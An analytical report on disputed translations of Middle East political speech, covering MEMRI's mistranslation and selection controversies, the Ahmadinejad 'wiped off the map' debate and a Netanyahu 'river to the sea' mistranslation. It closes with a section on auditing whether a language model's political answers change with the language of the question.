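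Elsewhere in the 2005 speech, Ahmadinejad said he wanted all of Palestine to come under Palestinian rule, the refugees to return, and a popular government to take over. People who had "come to this land from far away to plunder" it would have no right to take part in the decision. That would exclude most Israeli Jews from the new state's politics. In 2006 he said that "our path to a solution is elections", and Cole understood him to be proposing a single state in which all Israelis and Palestinians would vote. That explanation is hard to apply to the 2005 speech. If Ahmadinejad sincerely meant that in 2006, he had changed his position.

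All of the careful translations therefore support the second meaning, the end of Israel as a state, and none contains a call to kill its people. Teitelbaum argues that the speech was still a call for genocide, because "it is hard to wipe a country off the map without destroying its population". But the Persian doesn't contain the idiom "wipe off the map", and the Soviet example shows that a state can end without its population being destroyed. He has better evidence from a 2003 parade, where the Iranian military displayed a missile that could reach Israel with a banner saying Israel must be "uprooted and wiped off" history. That is hard to interpret as a forecast of peaceful collapse. However, this evidence concerns Iranian policy, and a better translation of the 2005 sentence would not change it.

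The difference mattered to the lawyers who argued about the speech on Opinio Juris because genocide requires specific intent. Avi Bell thought Ahmadinejad clearly wanted to eliminate Israel, but conceded that he had not directly called for a slaughter. Bell wrote that one could therefore argue Ahmadinejad lacked the required intent. In 2007 the US House of Representatives debated a resolution asking the UN Security Council to charge Ahmadinejad with violating the Genocide Convention. Representative Dennis Kucinich asked to put alternative translations on the record. The House adopted the resolution by 411 votes to 2.

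Politicians have since used the mistranslation both to accuse Iran and to defend it. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, told a French magazine in 2018 that none of his country's leaders had ever made such a threat against Israel. He said Ahmadinejad had only quoted Khomeini and meant that Israel would eventually disappear, according to JNS's *Iranian Foreign Minister Zarif's claim that Iran does not seek Israel's destruction*. Dan Meridor, an Israeli deputy prime minister, had accepted part of this argument in 2012. Common Dreams' *Israel's Deputy Prime Minister Admits Ahmadinejad Never Said Israel Should Be Wiped* (2012) emphasizes his concession about the wording, but in the same answer Meridor said that Iran's leaders call Israel "an unnatural creature" that will not survive.

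About ten years after the speech, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quoted Ahmadinejad as saying, "Israel must be wiped off the map." That is a defensible summary of his position, but the museum put it in quotation marks, and anyone who looks up the Persian can honestly reply that he never said it.

### Unclear audio: the Hamas children's programme

In April 2007, the Hamas-run channel Al-Aqsa TV broadcast a children's programme whose presenter, Farfour, wore a mouse costume. He and a young girl, Saraa, took a call from another girl, Sanabel, and asked what she would do for the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. MEMRI translated the clip, and American television channels picked up its most shocking line, in which Sanabel says, "We will annihilate the Jews."

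The sound was poor. Brian Whitaker, a Middle East editor at The Guardian, played the clip several times, as did a number of native Arabic speakers, and none of them could hear a word that might mean "annihilate". Global Voices' *Arabeyes* collects their objections. The Arab Desk's *More on MEMRI'S forgery* (2007), a blog post, sets the Arabic beside both English versions. These are the disputed answers from Sanabel:

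| Arabic, as The Arab Desk hears it | MEMRI | The Arab Desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *B'di arsem soora* | I will shoot | I'm going to draw a picture |
| *Bedna enqawem* | We want to fight | We are going to resist |
| *Betokhoona el yahood* | We will annihilate the Jews | The Jews will shoot us |
| *Bdi astash-hed* (unclear) | I will commit martyrdom | I'm going to become a martyr |

The first error is that MEMRI's text attributes the mouse's line to the girl and leaves out her actual answer. According to Whitaker, the mouse said "I'll shoot" while miming a rifle, apparently to prompt the girl, and she answered that she would draw a picture.

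In the third answer, the child says she expects Jews to shoot people like her, but MEMRI's translation says she wants to exterminate Jews. Akinblog reports that a MEMRI spokesperson defended the translation on CNN as "word for word" and "according to the syntax". Carmon, MEMRI's president, argued that the word for Jews comes at the end, so the sentence must describe something that people do to them. That would be a reasonable guess in English, but Arabic speakers often put the subject after the verb, and the *-na* at the end of *betokhoona* means "us".

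The translator may have made an honest mistake. "We shoot the Jews" would sound something like *bentokh el yahood* in the same dialect, which is fairly close to what the critics heard, especially on a bad telephone line. But that phrase also uses the verb for shooting, so a translator who misheard it would write "shoot", and the mishearing would not explain "annihilate".

The second and fourth answers are disputes about tone and association. *Enqawem* ordinarily means "resist", which can include armed resistance but doesn't have to. Carmon said on American television that when the girl talked about martyrdom "we know that this means" suicide bombing. The Arab Desk objected that a martyr is someone who dies defending family, religion or country. Neither meaning follows from the word alone. Hamas's use of "martyrdom operations" for suicide bombings gives Carmon's reading some basis, but Palestinians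 also use the word for civilians killed by an Israeli shell. In English, "become a martyr" could describe either a bomber or one of these civilians, while "commit martyrdom" excludes the civilians.

Haj Omar (2020), in *Ideology in the Translation of Political Speeches during the Arab-Israeli Conflict*, describes the same problem with *jihad*, which many international outlets translate as "holy war" whatever the context. He argues that a translator's employer influences such choices, and he expects this at outlets that support Hamas and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah as well as at Western and Israeli ones. A non-violent translation would be just as misleading when a commander is telling his men to fight.

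Subtitle translators have another possible excuse, because they have to shorten what people say to give viewers time to read it. *Technical vs Ideological Manipulation of MENA Political Narratives via Subtitling* (Belhaj, 2021) tries to separate changes explained by a lack of space from other changes. The thesis examines 1,264 subtitles in 60 clips, 20 each from MEMRI, Palestinian Media Watch and Monitor Mideast, and finds examples of ideological changes. Classifying the changes requires judgement, since a word can be both shorter and more politically convenient. The children's programme is an easy case, because "annihilate" is longer than "shoot" and so a lack of space doesn't explain the change.

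CNN withdrew the clip, but it is still disturbing when translated correctly. An adult in a mouse costume mimes shooting for a child, a presenter asks the child what she will sacrifice, and she says she will become a martyr. *Mickey Mouse hates Jews* (Beckett, 2007) reports that the Palestinian information minister called the programme "a mistaken approach" to the struggle with Israel. An accurate translation would have been enough to show that Hamas was teaching children to admire martyrdom, but the inaccurate one let Hamas's defenders talk about MEMRI instead.

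The critics also exaggerated. The Arab Desk blog claimed that Arabic political speech has no equivalent of "annihilate" and that the nearest word, *ibada*, normally refers to killing insects, but *ibada jama'iyya* is the standard Arabic term for genocide. The blog's case about the one recording was strong without this claim.

### Replaced words: "Zionism" and "Jews"

Halim Barakat, a Syrian novelist and sociologist at Georgetown University, wrote an essay titled "The Wild Beast that Zionism Created: Self-Destruction" for the London Arabic newspaper Al-Hayat. MEMRI published a translation under the title "Jews Have Lost Their Humanity". Barakat complained that MEMRI had replaced "Zionism" with "Jew" or "Judaism" every time he used it, and that this made criticism of Israeli policy look like antisemitism.

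Nobody who reads Arabic would confuse the words for Zionism (*sahyuniyya*) and Jews (*yahud*). The difference matters because Zionism is a political movement that people can oppose, as some Jews do, while a statement that Jews have lost their humanity condemns people for being Jewish. Barakat's own title is harsh, and a reader might still find the essay unfair or worse, but that reader would be judging what he wrote.

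Aviel Roshwald, another Georgetown professor, relied on MEMRI's translation when he accused Barakat in print of promoting a "demonization of Israel and of Jews". Barakat denied the accusation, and some colleagues supported him. He said that hate mail flooded his office.

Carmon answered such criticism in general terms in 2001, telling The Forward that "no one can show anything wrong about our translations". Barakat's charge is unusually easy to test, because a reader of Arabic could compare every *sahyuniyya* and *yahud* in the Al-Hayat article with MEMRI's English. If "Zionism" appears anywhere in the translation, Barakat overstated his case by saying "every time". The title alone would still support his main complaint, because it is the part that most people read.

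Replacing a word is not always an error. When a newspaper writes "Israel" for Ahmadinejad's "regime occupying Jerusalem", it loses the hostility of the original but still refers to the same thing. Translators can also make the opposite of the error Barakat complained about. Sanabel said *yahood* ("Jews"), and an English version in which she fears that "the Israelis" will shoot her would hide that she was talking about Jews on a children's programme.

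### Joined answers: the Mufti of Jerusalem

In November 2000 MEMRI translated an interview that the Grand Mufti of Jerusalem, the city's senior Muslim cleric, had given to the Egyptian magazine Al-Ahram al-Arabi. The interviewer asked him how he dealt with the Jews who were "besieging al-Aqsa" and were scattered around the mosque. MEMRI translated this as "How do you feel about the Jews?" It also cut the first part of his reply and joined the rest to his answer to the next question.

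*Arabsats Get the MEMRI Treatment* says that Whitaker debated MEMRI's work with Carmon by email in 2003. Whitaker raised the interview and said that the changes made Arabs "look more anti-Semitic than they are". Carmon admitted that the question had been mistranslated, but defended joining the replies, saying that both questions were about the same subject. He added that it was "perhaps reassuring" that Whitaker had needed to go back so far to find a mistake.

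The mistranslated question weakens Carmon's defence. The original question asked how the Mufti dealt with particular people around a particular mosque, a few weeks into a violent Palestinian uprising. The mistranslated version asked for his opinion of Jews everywhere, which makes an angry answer about a siege read as a statement about a people. MEMRI may have translated the answer perfectly, but the error Carmon conceded still changed its meaning.

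Editors can also misrepresent a speaker by joining two answers, even when both are about the same subject. Suppose an interviewer asks a mayor about the contractors who left a bridge unfinished, and the mayor calls them thieves. The interviewer then asks about builders in general, and the mayor says the city can't do without them. If an editor merges the two answers under the second question and trims them for length, the mayor can easily seem to be calling all builders thieves.

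Norman Finkelstein, an American political scientist, made a similar complaint about a television interview he gave in Lebanon. In 2006 MEMRI released a version in which he appeared to question how many people died in the Holocaust. He said MEMRI had edited the interview to make him look like a Holocaust denier, and he compared its techniques to those of the Nazis. The comparison is absurd, but anyone with the full broadcast could check his claim about the editing by watching what came before and after each cut.

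### A phrase that resembles a slogan: "from the river to the sea"

On 18 January 2024, Netanyahu said in Hebrew at a televised press conference that Israel would have to keep control of the land west of the Jordan River. An English narrator on the Israeli channel i24NEWS translated him as saying that Israel "has to control the entire area from the river to the sea". The Associated Press, The Guardian and Al Jazeera all reported him as saying that Israel must have "security control over the entire territory west of the Jordan River". Snopes, a fact-checking website, compares the versions.

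The first version spread quickly because it resembles "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", a slogan that protesters had been chanting throughout the war in Gaza. Some people consider the slogan antisemitic, and others hear a demand for equal rights. If Netanyahu had used the same words, he would have been either mocking the protesters or claiming for Israel the land he accused them of wanting to take from it.

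In Hebrew, "west of the Jordan" is *ma'arav la-Yarden*, while a literal "from the river to the sea" would be *min ha-nahar el ha-yam*. The two phrases sound very different, so a recording settles which one he used. The Jewish Press, an American newspaper, regretted that he "said no such thing" and gave the "west of the Jordan" wording. Its account deserves some extra weight because it would have welcomed the stronger statement.

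The land west of the Jordan ends at the Mediterranean, so the two phrases cover the same territory. Snopes concludes that the meaning was not in question in either translation. That seems right about the geography and about his opposition to a sovereign Palestinian state. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, responded that it was "not a new comment" and that the American government disagreed.

The i24NEWS version also omitted the word "security" (*bitchonit*) from *shlita bitchonit*, "security control". With security control, Israel could claim a right to send troops anywhere west of the Jordan River while Palestinians ran their own schools, courts and taxes. "Control the entire area" suggests that Israel would govern everything itself, which is a larger commitment. Omitting the adjective was probably the more serious mistake, although the slogan got the attention.

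i24NEWS later deleted its post, but Middle East Eye and others had already shared the translation. MEMRI had no part in this dispute. An Israeli channel had made its own prime minister sound more extreme, which a theory of hostile translators would not predict. A narrator working at speed may simply have used the phrase that everyone had been hearing for three months.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

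Publishing the original beside the translation is the easiest check, and these disputes show how much sooner it lets readers challenge a translation. MEMRI's clip of the children's programme included the Arabic sound, so Arabic speakers could challenge the translation within weeks. The Mufti interview was in print, so readers needed the right issue of an Egyptian magazine to check it. Carmon acknowledged that error more than two years after MEMRI made it.

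A literal gloss, which translates each word separately, helps readers who don't know the original language see where a translator has made a choice. Printing "from the page of time" under *az safhe-ye ruzegar* would have settled whether Ahmadinejad mentioned a map. Teitelbaum prints the Persian, a transliteration and a translation side by side, and names the specialist who helped with them, so even a reader who rejects his conclusion can use his evidence.

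A word-for-word gloss can also mislead if it stands alone. The Arab Desk describes a speech in which the Lebanese politician Walid Jumblatt called Syria's president one of the *hashasheen*, literally "hashish users". CNN translated the word as "Assassins", the name of a medieval sect known for political murder. Jumblatt was speaking on the anniversary of the killing of a former Lebanese prime minister, so CNN's version was clearly right, and a gloss would have been useful only as a note to it.

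Back-translation would have flagged the word "map", because a translator putting the English back into Persian would probably write *naqshe*, which Ahmadinejad did not say. It would not have shown whether the change mattered. It is also a poor check on translations of audio, because it tests the English without going back to the recording. A translator could easily put "We will annihilate the Jews" back into Arabic, and the result would match MEMRI's English but have little to do with what was recorded.

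A second, independent translation helps most when the audio is unclear. For Sanabel's last answer, The Arab Desk wrote "audio not clear" and listed three possible versions of the verb. Lameen Souag, an Algerian linguist quoted by Global Voices, advised English-language media to check any free translation with an independent source. Independence matters because two colleagues who expect the same thing from Hamas may mishear the same word.

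Marking cuts takes almost no effort. MEMRI could have printed both of the Mufti's questions in full and put an ellipsis where it removed part of his reply. Readers would still have depended on the translation of the first question, but they could have seen that he was answering two questions. In a video, a brief caption or a fade to black would mark each cut.

A visible correction of a mistranslation gives the old wording, the new wording and the date. If a channel only deletes the post, people who shared it are not told about the mistake, and anyone who remembers the original may suspect that the channel removed an embarrassing truth. If i24NEWS had published a note saying that Netanyahu had said "security control" and "west of the Jordan", anyone who came across the old version could have found the correction.

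These checks deal with one translation at a time, so they can't show how often a monitor makes mistakes. Whitaker, though a critic, wrote that MEMRI's translations are usually accurate, and Carmon thought the age of the Mufti mistake was a good sign, but both were giving impressions. To measure the error rate, someone could pick 200 published passages at random and have people who haven't seen the English translate them again. If none of the 200 contained a substantive error, the true rate would probably be below about 1.5%. It would take a much larger sample to find out whether the errors tend to make speakers look worse, because at a rate of 2%, 200 passages would contain only about four errors.

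## Disputes over selective translation

A monitor could translate every sentence correctly and still give readers a false idea of a country's press. When Whitaker exposed the mistakes in the Hamas children's programme, he called MEMRI's translations usually accurate but said MEMRI was "highly selective in what it chooses to translate", as Global Voices records. Checking translations against their originals cannot settle that complaint, because the evidence is in the articles MEMRI did not translate.

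### How accurate translations mislead

Suppose a country's media publish 10,000 items in a month and 200 of them, or 2%, are extreme. A monitor reads all 10,000 and translates 100, of which 80 are extreme.

| | Published | Translated | Chance of being translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme items | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Other items | 9,800 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Extreme share | 2% | 80% | |

Someone who reads only the translations will find that four items in five are extreme, when the true figure is one in fifty. The monitor was 196 times as likely to translate an extreme item as any other. A reader who knew that could divide the translated odds of 4 to 1 by 196 to get the true odds of 1 to 49. But if the monitor had been only 10 times as likely to translate extreme items, the same 100 translations would mean that about 29% of the press was extreme, so a reader can't work out the true share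 from the translations alone.

Selection can also hide a change. If the number of extreme items fell to 100 the next year, the monitor could still find 80 to translate, and its readers would see no improvement.

None of this changes what a particular person said. If one of the 80 items is a speech in which the defence minister promises to expel a minority, he made that promise whatever the 9,900 untranslated items contain, unless one of them includes a condition that the monitor cut. Claims about what he usually says are less secure. He may have given 50 speeches that year and made the promise only in the two that the monitor translated. One clear promise may be enough to establish a contradiction between what he tells voters and what he tells foreigners, but it can't show that he regularly contradicts himself.

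### The case against MEMRI

In August 2002 Whitaker published "Selective Memri" in The Guardian. He and several colleagues had been getting free, high-quality translations from MEMRI by email, as had many politicians and academics. *Narratives in and of Translation* (Baker, 2005) quotes his main charge that the stories MEMRI translated either reflected badly on Arabs or furthered Israel's political agenda. In an email debate with Carmon in 2003, Whitaker called MEMRI "basically a propaganda operation" that gave an unfair picture of the Arab media as a whole, according to Powerbase's *Yigal Carmon*.

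The novelist Laila Lalami wrote in The Nation that MEMRI "consistently picks the most violent, hateful rubbish it can find". Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said MEMRI selected material to suit the far right of Likud, Netanyahu's party, and didn't "present the whole picture".

Some critics distinguished selective translation from mistranslation. A contributor to the left-wing magazine CounterPunch had accused MEMRI of both, but withdrew the accusation of mistranslation and apologised for it in the magazine's *A Note on MEMRI and Translations* (2003). The writer still maintained that MEMRI published selective excerpts that could make opponents of the Israeli occupation look like religious extremists. William Rugh, a former American ambassador, also thought that MEMRI chose quotations to show Arabs preaching hatred, but accepted that it had not made them up.

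Whitaker searched MEMRI's website for "tsunami" in 2005, a few months after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, and found 14 video clips. In eight, clerics or other religious people said God had sent the wave as a punishment. Three covered Arab help for the victims, which had been considerable, and one of those focused on odd donations such as a 1988 Chevrolet. He also found only six clips about Lebanon from the month or so after the murder of its former prime minister Rafik Hariri. They barely touched on the political upheaval that followed, and one was about a television debate on wife-beating.

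These counts cover only what MEMRI's visitors saw, because Whitaker didn't count what the Arab channels broadcast. His figures therefore don't rule out that MEMRI's selection was roughly representative, though half of all Arab television coverage of the tsunami would have had to consist of clerics talking about sin, which is hard to believe.

Cole, the historian who disputed the "map" translation, made a better comparison. He said that more than once he had looked up a bigoted article MEMRI had translated and found, on the same opinion page, moderate articles arguing for tolerance that MEMRI had not translated. Someone at MEMRI had presumably seen those pages, so the difficulty of following so many newspapers can't explain the omissions. But Cole didn't say how many pages he had checked or how many had no moderate articles.

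### Carmon's defence

Carmon answered Cole in November 2004 with a letter threatening legal action against him and his university unless he retracted three claims: that MEMRI cherry-picked the Arabic press, that it received $60 million a year, and that it was in effect a public relations campaign for Likud. Cole refused to retract them. *Intimidation by Israeli-Linked Organization Aimed at US Academic* (Cole, 2004) includes the full letter.

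Cole's $60 million figure for MEMRI's funding was his weakest point. The Forward's *Media Watchdog Threatens To Sue Professor* reports that MEMRI's tax filings showed revenue of less than $2 million in 2002. Cole suspected that other offices received much more, but MEMRI's revenue was still far below $60 million in 2021.

Carmon answered the charge of cherry-picking by citing MEMRI's Reform Project, which looks for progressive voices in the Arab world and translates them. In Cardinale's interview *Yigal Carmon* (2007), he named amplifying such voices as one of MEMRI's two goals. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman respected MEMRI for translating "not only the ugly stuff but the courageous liberal, reformist Arab commentators as well". The project rebuts the claim that MEMRI translates nothing to Arabs' credit, but it does not necessarily make the whole collection representative.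 *Bloggers Respond* (Cole, 2004) quotes the blog Abu Aardvark, which argued that the project added a second distortion by picking pro-American reformers who mainly criticise other Arabs. The lively arguments that most Arabs followed, about political Islam, democracy and foreign policy, appeared in neither collection.

In the hypothetical example, the monitor could use its 20 remaining translations on items by brave reformers. Readers would then picture a country of fanatics and a few dissidents, and still know nothing about most of the other 9,800 items.

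Carmon also challenged Whitaker to name trends and views that MEMRI had missed, and complained that he got no answer. The request was fair, and Whitaker's later examples of tsunami relief and Lebanese politics partly answered it. But a monitor can cover every trend and still get the proportions wrong, since one moderate text among 100 translations is enough for it to say that it hasn't missed the moderates.

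His argument about where the articles came from was stronger. He said that quoting Al-Ahram in Egypt was like quoting The New York Times. A hateful column in a government-controlled national newspaper is more important than the same column in an obscure newsletter, because an editor close to the government allowed it. But Cole's observation about opinion pages applies to prominent newspapers too, and Whitaker complained that MEMRI rarely told readers how significant a publication was or how typical the opinion was.

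The British journalist John Lloyd, writing in the New Statesman in 2003, thought that the range of MEMRI's material weakened the accusation that it picked the worst examples. He also pointed out that some Arab liberals supported its work. The range does show that hateful writing was not confined to one or two outlets, but it is weak evidence of how common such writing was, because the Arabic press is enormous. If 100 outlets each published 50 items a day and 2% were extreme, a monitor would have more than 36,000 extreme items to choose from every year.

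In 2006 the Jerusalem Post journalist Ruthie Blum Leibowitz asked Carmon how anyone could trust research organised around an agenda. He compared himself to an archaeologist who sets out to reveal a buried city, and said that bias would mean trying to prove that something existed when it didn't (Blum Leibowitz, in *One on one with Yigal Carmon if MEMRI serves*). By that definition, selection could never be biased, since every article MEMRI translates does exist. But a selection of real articles can still mislead readers about what is typical, just as an archaeologist who dug up only palaces would be wrong to conclude that most people had lived in them.

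In the same interview, Carmon recalled that when he showed Israelis tapes of Arafat calling for jihad in the 1990s, journalists and politicians attacked him. He told them, "it's not me; it's him", which was a good answer because the tapes were evidence about Arafat. Carmon also credited Mahmoud Abbas with speaking out against terrorism in front of young people in the refugee camps and with condemning it on moral grounds three times, so he could notice a Palestinian leader's better statements.

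A claim about the press as a whole needs different evidence. According to Whitaker, Carmon told a congressional committee in 2002 that the Arab media had "overwhelmingly approved" of the September 11 attacks. A collection of approving articles, however large, cannot establish that. A year later MEMRI said it had never claimed to represent the view of the Arabic media and only reflected "general trends which are widespread and topical", but calling a trend "widespread" is still a claim about how common it is.

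### Titles, excerpts and grouping

Mona Baker, a translation scholar at the University of Manchester, writes in the abstract of *Narratives of terrorism and security* (2010) that attempts to discredit programmes such as MEMRI's by questioning the accuracy of individual translations "miss the point". In her view, what matters is the narrative that the translations create together.

Baker calls such a story a narrative, meaning an account of the world that people believe and act on. No narrative can include every event, so whoever constructs one has to select some and leave others out. Baker calls this selective appropriation. The narrator also has to link the events as causes and effects. Two people can agree that Israel assassinates Palestinian militants and that Palestinian bombers kill Israelis, and still disagree about which is a response to the other. People who hear a narrative often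 enough come to treat it as background knowledge.

Translators can influence a story without getting a word wrong, which Baker calls framing. *Reenquadrando o conflito na tradução* (Baker, 2018), a Portuguese version of a 2007 article, gives the example of Hong Kong in 1997. The event is usually called the transfer of sovereignty in English and the return to the motherland in Chinese. A translator who picks one of these names also takes a side in the argument about who Hong Kong belonged to.

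Titles, excerpts and grouping can influence readers more than the translation of single words. Suppose a monitor finds five newspaper columns about a bombing, takes from each the sentence that expresses some sympathy with the bombers, and publishes the five sentences together as "Arab Press Celebrates Attack". The excerpts leave out that two of the columnists went on to condemn the killing of civilians. Grouping the columns makes five writers look like a movement, although 30 other newspapers may have printed nothing similar. Readers see the title first, so it shapes how they interpret the excerpts, and they will remember it longest.

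Press notices that MEMRI displayed on its website show that readers can take a selection of translated articles to represent a country's whole press. Baker quotes one from 2003 in which the Weekly Standard, a conservative American magazine, praised MEMRI for translating "the ravings of the Saudi and Egyptian press", though the magazine had seen only a selection.

Baker calls MEMRI's work a "full-blown programme of demonisation", but her theory alone can't support that charge. She holds that nobody, including translators and scholars, has a neutral position outside all narratives, so BBC Monitoring must also appropriate selectively whenever it chooses what to translate. Finding selective appropriation in a monitor's work therefore doesn't show that the monitor is unfair. To show that, someone has to compare what the monitor chose with what it could have chosen.

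### Arabic editorials about Daesh

Hijjo, Kaur and Kadhim applied Baker's ideas to MEMRI in *Reframing the Arabic Narratives on Daesh in the English Media* (Open Linguistics, 2019). They compared 46 Arabic editorials about Daesh, the Arabic acronym for the group usually called Islamic State or ISIS in English, with the 25 English articles in which MEMRI had translated them between 2013 and 2016. There are fewer English articles because MEMRI usually combines several editorials, most often three to five, under one title. The comparison covered titles, word choices and the explanations that MEMRI inserted in square brackets.

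The researchers concluded that MEMRI's titles completely reframe the originals, and that its excerpts, introductions, bracketed additions and religious vocabulary all support a narrative of Arabs and Muslims as terrorists. Their main example is a column about young Saudis who go to fight in Syria. Its Arabic title means roughly that those who want to go need "another address" and "security". In its title, MEMRI instead attributes to a "Saudi Journalist" the view that nothing is wrong with the idea of jihad in Syria, but that al-Qaeda has twisted it. The columnist's nationality had been in a footnote, and al-Qaeda appears in only one of the article's six paragraphs. An English reader would certainly approach the column differently from an Arabic one, but MEMRI's title might still be a reasonable summary of the argument, a possibility the researchers hardly consider.

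Their objections to particular words are less convincing. They say MEMRI should have translated *jihad* as "fight", because Muslims in Syria were fighting one another and the religious sense did not apply. But the Arabic title uses the word *jihad*, and in the column the young men remember what their teachers told them about its virtues and recite a saying of the Prophet. "Fight" would have left out the word's religious sense in a passage about religious motives.

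Another objection concerns a young man who types into Google that he wants to join the jihad in Syria. In the Arabic, some people advise him to donate "to them", since they don't need men. MEMRI translated this as "donate [the mujahideen money]", where *mujahideen* means the fighters. The researchers argue that "them" means suffering Syrian civilians, and that MEMRI turned a charitable gift into funding for terrorism. But "them" more likely means the fighters, since the advice is that they don't need men. The researchers are right that the Arabic doesn't mention money, though the brackets at least show that MEMRI added it.

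They also object to translating *jizya*, a tax that Islamic states charged non-Muslims, as "poll tax". Their reason is that women, children and the poor were exempt, whereas a poll tax, by one dictionary's definition, falls on every adult. The difference is real, but historians also commonly use "poll tax", so the translation is weak evidence of a political motive.

The study can show how MEMRI presented some articles, but it can't support a general claim about selection because the researchers looked only at editorials MEMRI had translated, not at those it passed over. They don't say how they chose these 46 editorials, how many of the 25 titles changed the meaning, or whether independent readers agreed with their judgements. Most of the detailed analysis concerns one column. Their stated aim of correcting a Western stereotype of Islam is respectable, but it may have made them quick to see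 bad faith. They emailed MEMRI in August 2016 to ask who its translators were and what methods they used, and had received no reply by the time they wrote, which doesn't help MEMRI's case.

A related paper, *Reframing the Islamic glossary in the English translations of the Arabic editorials*, uses an even narrower sample, found by searching MEMRI's archive for articles that linked Daesh with Islamic terms. Selecting articles this way guaranteed that they would contain religious vocabulary.

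### Selection in other outlets

Russian readers of inoSMI can be misled in the same way by accurate translations of Western articles. In 2009 its owner promised more balance, which suggests that its managers thought the selection had been lopsided. If a Western newspaper prints 100 articles in a day and a website translates only the one about Russia, the website's readers may conclude that the West thinks about Russia constantly, even if the article is friendly.

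The same complaint has been made about outlets whose politics are nothing like MEMRI's. In *Narrative Reframing in Conflict Subtitling*, Altarabin and Hamdaqa (2025), both of the Islamic University of Gaza, examined an Al Jazeera documentary about an Israeli military operation in Nuseirat, in Gaza. Using Baker's model, they studied how the English subtitles handled loaded Arabic expressions about hostages, resistance and civilian casualties, and found a great deal of selective appropriation. Unlike a monitoring group, Al Jazeera was subtitling its own film and so choosing how to present itself to foreigners, but viewers who knew no Arabic still depended on someone else's choices.

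### Counting what a monitor leaves out

Whitaker, Cole and Carmon argued for years about whether MEMRI's selection was fair, but none of them compared it with a random sample of the Arabic press, and neither did Hijjo and colleagues. One of Cole's readers came closer than any of them, in a letter to Carmon that Cole's *MEMRI and Bias* (2004) reproduces. The reader had looked through "Cartoons from the Middle East Media", a section of MEMRI's website with about 750 cartoons, sorted essentially by whether they attacked Israel, the United States or both. He then looked at a few Arabic newspapers online and found cartoons about Arab politicians, Europe and the United Nations, with a far smaller share about Israel and America.

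He had the right idea, but he gave no counts and picked the newspapers himself when he was already annoyed with MEMRI. It is also unsurprising that a collection of cartoons about two countries focuses on them. The fault may have been in the section's name, which suggested a broader scope.

A proper study would first define the press in question, for instance as every opinion article published in one year by the 12 Arabic newspapers that MEMRI quotes most. Researchers would draw 1,000 of these articles at random and add the originals of everything that MEMRI translated from the same newspapers that year. They would mix the two groups and use the complete Arabic texts, so that MEMRI's titles and cuts couldn't influence the readers. Arabic readers would then sort the articles without knowing which ones MEMRI had chosen. MEMRI could nominate half of these readers and its critics the other half.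 The readers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as extreme, which might well be the hardest part, and two of them would judge each article separately.

If 20 of the 1,000 random articles were extreme, the true share would probably be between 1% and 3%, which is precise enough to compare with almost any figure for MEMRI's selection. The researchers could also give more weight to newspapers with more readers, to test Carmon's argument about prominence. Officials and journalists everywhere prefer alarming material to articles on subjects such as water prices, so the researchers could run BBC Monitoring's translations through the same process to see how far an organisation with a broader brief also leans towards such material.

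A large gap would not prove that MEMRI was dishonest, because a project that follows jihadists is supposed to translate them, and few people would want it to add harmless material for balance. Readers could use the size of the gap to judge how much to discount the general impression. A small gap would strongly support Carmon's claim about widespread trends.

Monitors could give readers much of this information without waiting for a study. Their staff already look through the material, so they could keep a tally and publish it with the translations. In the invented example, the monitor would only need to add that it had read 10,000 items that month, judged 200 of them extreme and translated 80 of those.

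## How to test whether a language model's answers change with the language

An auditor who compares a language model's answers in two languages has to ask each question many times, because the model may answer the same question differently even within one language. Most models pick each word partly at random from a list of likely words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it picks less likely words more often. So if a model's Spanish answer contradicts its English one, the auditor also has to check how often its English answers contradict each other.

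### Choosing and translating the questions

An auditor's choice of questions can be as one-sided as a monitor's choice of speeches. Questions about Crimea and Kashmir, for example, don't show how a model answers questions about taxes. Many auditors therefore use a ready-made questionnaire, often the Political Compass, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as the claim that economic globalisation should mainly serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. The answers produce an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. The test has official versions in many languages. But Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, warn that its statements are dated and that a score of zero does not necessarily represent the political centre of any country.

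Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used questions from 48 Swiss federal votes, which come with official translations because the government publishes explanatory texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Few countries produce such material. Most auditors start from English, which weakens the test even when the translation is good. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues in which translated tests had a correlation of 0.47 with the judgement of local people, compared with 0.68 for tests written in the local language.

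If there is no official version, a second translator who has not seen the originals should back-translate the questions. This can catch errors like those described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), which examined school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version left out the "not". In another problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass". Peter and colleagues found many of these errors because strong models kept getting the same translated problems wrong. Political questions have no correct answer to check against, so an auditor could easily report the effect of a mistranslation as a political opinion.

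*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) audited nine models on 24 disputed issues, using prompts translated by software. A translation error may have affected some of the answers. One of the English questions printed in the paper asks which side "is justified" in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian version keeps "justified", but the Russian version uses *vystupila*, so it asks roughly which side "came forward". If a model named different countries in Russian and Ukrainian, it might just have been answering different questions. The study used three wordings of each question, so one bad prompt would not necessarily have decided a result. Back-translation would probably have exposed the error.

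### Asking the questions

The auditor asks the model each question in a new conversation. Otherwise, agreeing with a tax rise may make the model more likely to give a consistent answer to the next question, about public spending. The model version and settings should be the same in every language. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its public name, so the auditor should record the exact version and the date.

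Most audits make the model choose from a few fixed answers, which are easy to count. The model then can't say that it depends, as many models would to an ordinary user. Debevc and colleagues let models write a free answer in English before asking which option matched it best, and this systematically changed the political scores. Comparing forced choices across languages therefore shows only whether those choices differ. The difference in answers to open questions may be larger, smaller or absent.

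Models can also favour an option because of its position in the list. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, so it would look fairly authoritarian whatever the statements were. A model that picked the first option more often in French than in English would seem to have different politics in the two languages. An auditor can prevent this by reversing the order of the options half the time.

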